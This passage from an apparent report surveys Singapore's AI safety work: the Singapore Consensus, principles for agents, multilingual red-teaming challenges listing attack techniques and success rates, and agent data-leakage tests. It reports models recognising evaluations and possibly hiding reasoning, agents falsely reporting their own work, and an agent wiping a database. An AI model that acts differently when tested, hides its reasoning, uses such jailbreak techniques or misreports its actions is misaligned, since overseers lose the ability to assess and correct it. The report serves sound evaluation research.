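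Both versions recommend such proofs for code that AI writes, the software around a model and the measures used to contain it. Both also state that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier models behave. The 2026 version drops the sentence about a 100% guarantee and adds that the methods are not yet practical for frontier systems.

A neural network is also a program, and its arithmetic is well defined, but proofs about ordinary programs rely on their structure. If one function checks the address and another sends the message, an engineer can prove something about each and combine the results. Ong's model-checking algorithm likewise works from the short set of rules that generates an infinite tree. A large language model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can identify which of them perform a particular task, such as checking the address.

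Checking every case is also infeasible. In a simple kind of network, each unit either switches off or passes its input on, so a hundred units allow up to 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations, and language models have far more units. Researchers have proved useful facts about small networks, for example that slightly changing an image will not change the label the network gives it. To prove that a chatbot never helps to build a weapon, they would also need to express that property as a formula, as with Ong's algorithm, and nobody has done so.

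One possible way round this is to extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and verify the code. Song and colleagues explain the limits of this approach by noting that a physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket can usually write a program for it, but could not write down exactly how they recognise their mother. Much of what language models do with ordinary language is probably closer to the second task, and so hard to rewrite as code.

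### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The 2025 version described AI's ability to undermine human control as growing but still insufficient for a loss of control. The 2026 version repeats that judgement, but its contributors also describe behaviour that undermines oversight as a present obstacle to testing, which means a model may be hard to assess even if it cannot escape human control. Models exploit loopholes in how tests are scored, and they can often tell when they are being tested.

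The Singapore Consensus mentioned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, only in passing in 2025, in a passage on the theory of agents, but gave it a subsection in 2026. The main example is an assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo did not consider its results reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, because the model so often wrote that it might be in a test.

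Volkswagen's diesel cars posed a similar problem for regulators. Their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, whereas a language model may pick up evaluation awareness from the same skill at reading context that makes it useful. For example, a conveniently placed password in the first email of a test scenario looks suspicious to a person as well.

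The 2026 contributors propose removing such clues, watching for suspicious behaviour during tests and giving outside testers secure access to models. They do not know how reliably future models will recognise a well-designed test. Apollo noticed the problem because the model wrote down its suspicions, and developers may be tempted to train it to stop writing them down. Both versions warn that pressure on a model's written reasoning can teach it to hide what it is doing, so the model might stop mentioning tests but still behave differently in them.

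The discussion of misuse also became more concrete. In 2025, help with cyberattacks was a hypothetical example of an unacceptable risk. By 2026, the contributors cited Anthropic's report that attackers had used its model for a largely automated campaign. They added that new models had raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. In biology, several developers had said they could no longer rule out a "high" risk of misuse. The contributors warned that a major AI-enabled attack may be possible "within months or years".

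The biological evidence is harder to interpret. A developer may be unable to rule out a risk either because the model is dangerous or because the tests are poor. Models have outperformed experts with doctorates on a test of advice about virology experiments, but growing a virus also takes equipment and practical skill. Uplift studies address this by comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help, and the 2026 version recommends more of them.

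The Singapore Consensus covered open-weight models in a paragraph on tampering in 2025 and gives them their own section in 2026. According to the 2026 version, they are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability. Other estimates fall within this range. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Earlier that year, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its index of general capability.

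*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months for recent open models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

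The estimate of 3 to 12 months is therefore sound, but too broad for much practical planning. When a closed model shows a dangerous new skill, the lag is roughly the time defenders have before anyone can download a model with the same skill. A power company might replace a vulnerable system in a year but not in three months.

Open models may also have weaker safeguards to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Better refusals would help against casual misuse, but a determined user could remove them by training the model further.

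### Ten principles for AI agents

The 2026 companion report is about managing AI agents, which the Singapore AISI also tests. A person can read a chatbot's bad advice and ignore it, but an agent may act before anyone checks what it is doing. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent wiped a software company's database. The report sets out ten principles, grouped by the stage at which they matter most.

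| Stage | Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | Give an agent only the access its current task needs |
| | Traceable identity | Make clear which agent acted and on whose authority |
| | Auditability | Keep records from which people can reconstruct its actions |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Match tests and release conditions to the agent's autonomy and setting |
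| | Adversarial resilience | Withstand, detect and recover from attacks |
| | Multi-agent stability | Limit failures that arise when agents interact |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Check that the agent still behaves as it did when approved |
| | Interruptibility | Let people pause, stop and reverse its actions without interference from the agent |
| | Legibility | Make its decisions understandable |
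| | Human oversight | Require human decisions at the points where they matter |

Least privilege is an old rule of computer security that gives each person or program only the access it needs. Companies usually give an employee or a program a fixed set of permissions, but an agent's tasks keep changing, so its permissions should change with them. An agent that updates one customer's address needs to read one record and change one field. It doesn't need the rest of the database or the ability to send email, and it should lose its access when it finishes. With these limits, a fraudster who hijacks the agent through instructions hidden in a customer's message can steal much less.

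Developers also isolate agents from the rest of the computer. Anthropic advises limiting its coding agent's access to both files and the network, since an attacker can use either one to get round a limit on the other. An agent with no network access but free use of files could alter a program that does have network access. Many of these limits depend on the organisation that installs the agent. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, can run with all of its user's permissions, so an attacker who takes it over may control the whole machine. Least privilege also cannot prevent the misuse of access that a task requires. For example, an agent that has to email customers can still send one customer's data to another.

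Multi-agent stability concerns failures that no agent causes alone. Suppose one agent summarises complaints, another approves refunds and a third writes to customers. The first misreads a complaint, the second treats the summary as fact, and the third sends a letter repeating the mistake. If the first agent later reads that letter, the letter will seem to confirm its error. Even without such a loop, ten agents working in sequence, each getting 99% of its steps right, complete only about 90% of jobs without an error. An extra agent that checks the others may not help much if it runs on the same model and makes the same mistakes.

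The proposed safeguards include caps on the damage one failure can do, limits on how far agents may delegate work, and a check of every sensitive action against fixed rules. Testing is harder when the agents belong to different companies, which may not want to reveal how their products work. As a result, each company can show that its own agent is safe even though no one has tested the agents together.

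The companion report finds the most agreement, in both policy and practice, on the three design principles. Least privilege is among the clearest cases, because official bodies in Singapore, the United States and China recommend it and developers already have tools for it from ordinary computer security. Multi-agent stability is among the newest principles, and the contributors name security between agents and the safety of the outside tools agents use as the main open problems. Legibility falls in between. Regulators have long asked for explanations of automated decisions, but methods for explaining a single model output work poorly for a long chain of actions.

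"Mature" here means that many organisations have adopted similar practices. The report draws largely on developers' own documents and official guidance, which show what companies do or recommend but seldom whether it prevents accidents. For example, many products provide human oversight by asking a person to approve important actions, but Anthropic and Perplexity have both warned that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading.

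The principles are meant for agents that malfunction, or that someone hijacks or misuses. The contributors leave out agents that work as engineered but competently pursue a goal their developers did not intend. Least privilege could still limit the damage from such an agent, but tests before release would be less reliable, because an agent that recognised them could behave well until they ended.

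## What the Digital Trust Centre and the AI Safety Institute study and test

The Singapore AISI mainly tests whether a model's safeguards hold across languages and cultures, and whether AI agents act safely while doing ordinary work. Developers do much of their safety training and testing in English, so a model that refuses a request in English may comply when someone asks in Telugu. An agent can also complete its task unsafely, for example by arranging the right meeting but attaching confidential notes to the invitation.

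### Safeguards in other languages

Singapore led a test of AI models in ten languages for the network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The institutes produced more than 6,000 translations of about 700 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore used Moonshot, an open-source testing tool, to put the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Speakers of each language at the partner institutes then judged whether the answers were acceptable.

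On average, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable (the report does not reveal which model was which). Most languages scored slightly below English, by no more than 10 to 15 points. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, English scored 8 points below the highest-scoring language for one model and 14 below for the other.

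The results come from a single run per language, and few people graded each one. Translation also changed what some prompts tested. Canada's graders judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in 2016. A prompt meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in *The Waste Land* therefore no longer did so. Lam's argument that safety depends on local norms applies to the tests as well as the models.

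The Singapore AI Safety Institute also lists a project with Japan's institute on translating local safety benchmarks, but doesn't name the languages or report any results. The ten-language test shows why this work is needed, because some of its 48 prompts from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese benchmark, mentioned Japanese media figures whom a model may not recognise in another language.

IMDA has run two red teaming challenges, in which people try to make models fail. In the first, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, experts from nine Asian countries met in November 2024 to test four models for stereotypes about social groups in the experts' own countries. They found more than 1,000 prompts that produced such stereotypes. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* lists the models as Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION, which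 is designed for Southeast Asia.

The second challenge, in January 2026, was about leaks of private data. More than 80 people from 14 countries attacked seven simulated applications, once in English and once in a language of their country. Each application contained a secret piece of text, and an attack succeeded if it extracted the text. The applications ran on Google's Gemma 3 or a version of SEA-LION. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), written with the technology company Terra Systems, gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

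| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the purpose of a request through wording or choice of language | 48% | 59% |
| Spelling or encoding protected words in unusual ways | 22% | 53% |
| Appealing to authority, politeness or local custom | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46% | 47% |

The large difference is in the second row, and the last row shows almost none. Social appeals worked better in English. The figures support IMDA's conclusion that developers cannot rely on English safeguards alone, but not the claim that attacks are generally easier in other languages. The same people attacked both versions of each application, so what they learned from one could have helped them with the other.

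IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a summary of early findings, reports that one participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the secret from an application in English, but got it at once in Khmer. This is one person's experience with one application, so the averages are better evidence. Vietnamese participants found that prompts that had worked on their own applications worked less well on those in other languages, such as Malay. A developer would therefore have to test each language separately.

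### AI judges

Grading thousands of answers in ten languages takes a lot of human time, so testers often use another model to do it. In the ten-language test, this AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 19% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Its most common mistake was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair, the tested model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader thought it still encouraged the user to go ahead.

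*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a study with Canada, examined whether AI judges are consistent. The National Research Council of Canada carried it out for the Canadian institute, and one of the study's four authors works for IMDA. Six models graded answers to 356 queries in English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Of the queries, 300 were requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for decisions such as whom to hire, and the other 56 concerned violence, crime and other obvious harms.

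Two judges who each label 95% of answers safe at random will agree about 90% of the time, so a simple agreement rate can be misleading. The researchers therefore also used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the judges decided whether English answers were safe, alpha was 0.60 for the obvious harms but −0.04 for advice, even though they agreed on 74% of the advice answers.

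The disagreement was partly about what "safe" means. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a model should not give advice in regulated fields. GPT-4o mini, which had also written the answers it was grading, gave every piece of advice the same verdict in all six languages. Its verdicts were perfectly consistent but would be useless for finding the bad answers.

The study had no human grades, so it measured whether the judges were consistent, not whether they were right. Its published agreement figures for French and Farsi advice are identical on all six grading criteria, which looks like a copying error. But *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) independently supports the general finding. It tested five models across 25 languages and found an average consistency of about 0.3 on a similar scale.

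### Agents at ordinary work

The network's next exercise tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that Singapore used Moonshot again and gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The agents worked with simulated tools, such as email. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were ordinary requests, but an attacker had hidden instructions in a file or web page. A third group was ordinary but easy to get wrong, such as posting a file of tweets when one of them contained a password.

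The better model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The other averaged 23%. Results were slightly better in English overall, but only because of the better model. Two AI judges also graded the runs. The more accurate judge's grades differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language.

These pass rates are hard to read as measures of safety because a low score could mean that an agent was dangerous or just that it was incompetent. An agent failed if it leaked a password, but it could also fail an ordinary task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of ordinary tasks ended in such technical failures, and translation errors broke some of the tools in other languages. Seah and colleagues present the exercise mainly as a way to improve testing methods, and warn that the samples were small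 and each test ran only once.

Singapore and South Korea then designed a test that scores the two things separately. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) used 12 realistic tasks with no attacker. The tasks included welcoming new employees, handling refunds, booking flights and moving software settings from a private repository to a public one. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every task ten times with each of three large models, two closed and one open-weight, for 720 runs in all. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email contained a password. If an agent never sent the email, that criterion did not count.

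The results for one closed model, Model A, show why completion and safety have to be scored together. In Singapore's runs of the six tasks it had developed, this model completed the task correctly in 23 of 60 runs and met every safety criterion in 31. Those two totals are compatible with any number of fully successful runs from 0 to 23. Scoring each run on both counts gives the answer:

| | Fully safe | Not fully safe | Total |
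|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 10 | 13 | 23 |
| Not fully correct | 21 | 16 | 37 |
| Total | 31 | 29 | 60 |

Only 10 runs did everything right. The 13 in the top right are the most worrying, because a user who checked only the finished work would think they had gone well. In the delivery task, an extreme case, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices, which were confidential. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models completed this task every time but always broke at least one safety criterion, while the third never broke any.

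Across all the models and both sets of tasks, between 15% and 58% of runs were fully correct and fully safe. The agents met at least 74% of the individual criteria for correctness and at least 80% of those for safety. The rates for whole runs were lower because a run had to meet every criterion, and each had about ten or more. An agent that meets each criterion 85% of the time would meet all ten in about 20% of runs, if failures are independent.

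Some agents also gave false accounts of their work. One reasoned that it must not tell a customer about her "critical" risk rating, included the rating in a message to her, and then reported that it had not revealed it. Another announced that a flight payment had gone through while the browser still showed the payment page, and added the flights to a calendar. A supervisor who relied on the agents' reports would have missed both failures. The graders caught such cases by checking what the agents sent and did.

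The Singaporean and Korean institutes got different scores from the same models and tasks. On the Singaporean tasks, the strongest model was fully correct and safe in 58% of Singapore's runs but 35% of Korea's, so the scores partly reflect how each institute built its test. The simulated user also made errors, in one case confirming a flight booking that did not exist. Evaluation awareness was rare and appeared only in the flight task, where one agent treated the exchange as a demonstration and invented a reservation.

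The grading seems more reliable than in the earlier exercises. People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the AI judge on 99% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 96% in Korea's. In an earlier round, described in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), people and the judge disagreed on 18% of the safety scores. The institutes refined the test after that round, but they also changed the models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better criteria.

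The earlier round also shows how a weak agent can seem safe. In Korea's runs, 82% of the safety criteria did not apply to the smallest model because it never got far enough to leak anything, and it met 60% of those that did apply.

The testers gave agents access to files they did not need, to see what the agents would do with them. Least privilege, which limits each agent to the files it needs, would have prevented some of these leaks, but not the refund agent's, because that agent had to read the risk rating.

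### NTU's share and the DTC's research

Little of this testing can be clearly attributed to NTU. IMDA ran the red teaming challenges, and the Canadian study lists an IMDA author but nobody from NTU. That author, Akriti Vij, is also one of the four people credited to the Singapore AISI in the study with Korea. The reports on the network's two exercises list contributors without affiliations. Those contributors include Lee Wan Sie of IMDA and Yongsen Zheng, who may be the "Y. Zheng" who has published with Lam through the DTC. NTU staff may have done more than these lists show, since the DTC and IMDA share the institute's technical work.

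The university's part is clearer in research. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists six projects on its NTU website, and only three are at the university:

| Institution | Subjects of the projects |
|---|---|
| NTU | Checking computations when some participants may cheat; making generative AI more robust and less likely to invent facts; finding and reducing unfair or toxic output from image generators |
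| A*STAR | Testing AI for unfairness and repairing it; verifying systems that learn by trial and error |
| National University of Singapore | Evaluating methods that explain AI decisions |

The wider research programme includes machine unlearning, watermarks for AI-generated content and the use of language models to attack other language models. The Digital Trust Centre also works on digital identity and secure computing. The 11 papers for 2026 in its *Our Publications* include one on reducing hallucinations in models that interpret images, two on explaining AI decisions, and others on encryption and biometric login.

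One of the 2026 papers, *From Pretrain to Pain*, concerns attacks on video models by someone who does not know what task the model will perform. This matters for open-weight models because an attacker can study the public model before a company adapts it for a use such as security cameras. A 2025 paper that Lam co-wrote, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal*, applies to cases such as several hospitals training a model together without pooling their patients' records. If one hospital later withdraws, unlearning aims to remove its influence without retraining the model from the start, and certification adds a guarantee about the result. In the Consensus, unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge, and a method that works for one purpose may not work for the other.

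*PrivAgentFlow*, a 2025 paper on controlling privacy in agents that use the web, is the centre's closest work to the institute's tests. It is about designing agents that protect private data, while the Korean study measures how often agents mishandle it.

### Everyday and severe risks

The 2026 Consensus warns of major cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that undermines human control. Singapore's tests have mostly covered privacy, fraud and ordinary crime. The institute also studies emotional dependency on AI and "cognitive offloading", in which people leave their thinking to a machine.

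The testers give reasons for what they test, but none explains why the institute does less on severe risks. Seah and colleagues chose fraud and data leaks partly because they are common in the real world. Baek and colleagues write that work on dangerous capabilities and deliberate misuse "remains important" but misses what goes wrong in routine use. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, IMDA's Darshini Ramiah explains the interest in languages by noting that many safety tests use English, while companies increasingly deploy AI in Thai, Vietnamese and Khmer. These are good reasons to fill gaps in testing, and a small institute may do more good that way than by repeating British tests of hacking skills.

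The work on languages may also help with severe risks. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the ten-language test as evidence that safeguards can weaken outside English. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) But the ten-language test had no category for such weapons, and the two models it used are now much less capable than the most advanced ones. It gives developers a reason to check their strongest models in other languages, but does not show whether those models have the same weakness.
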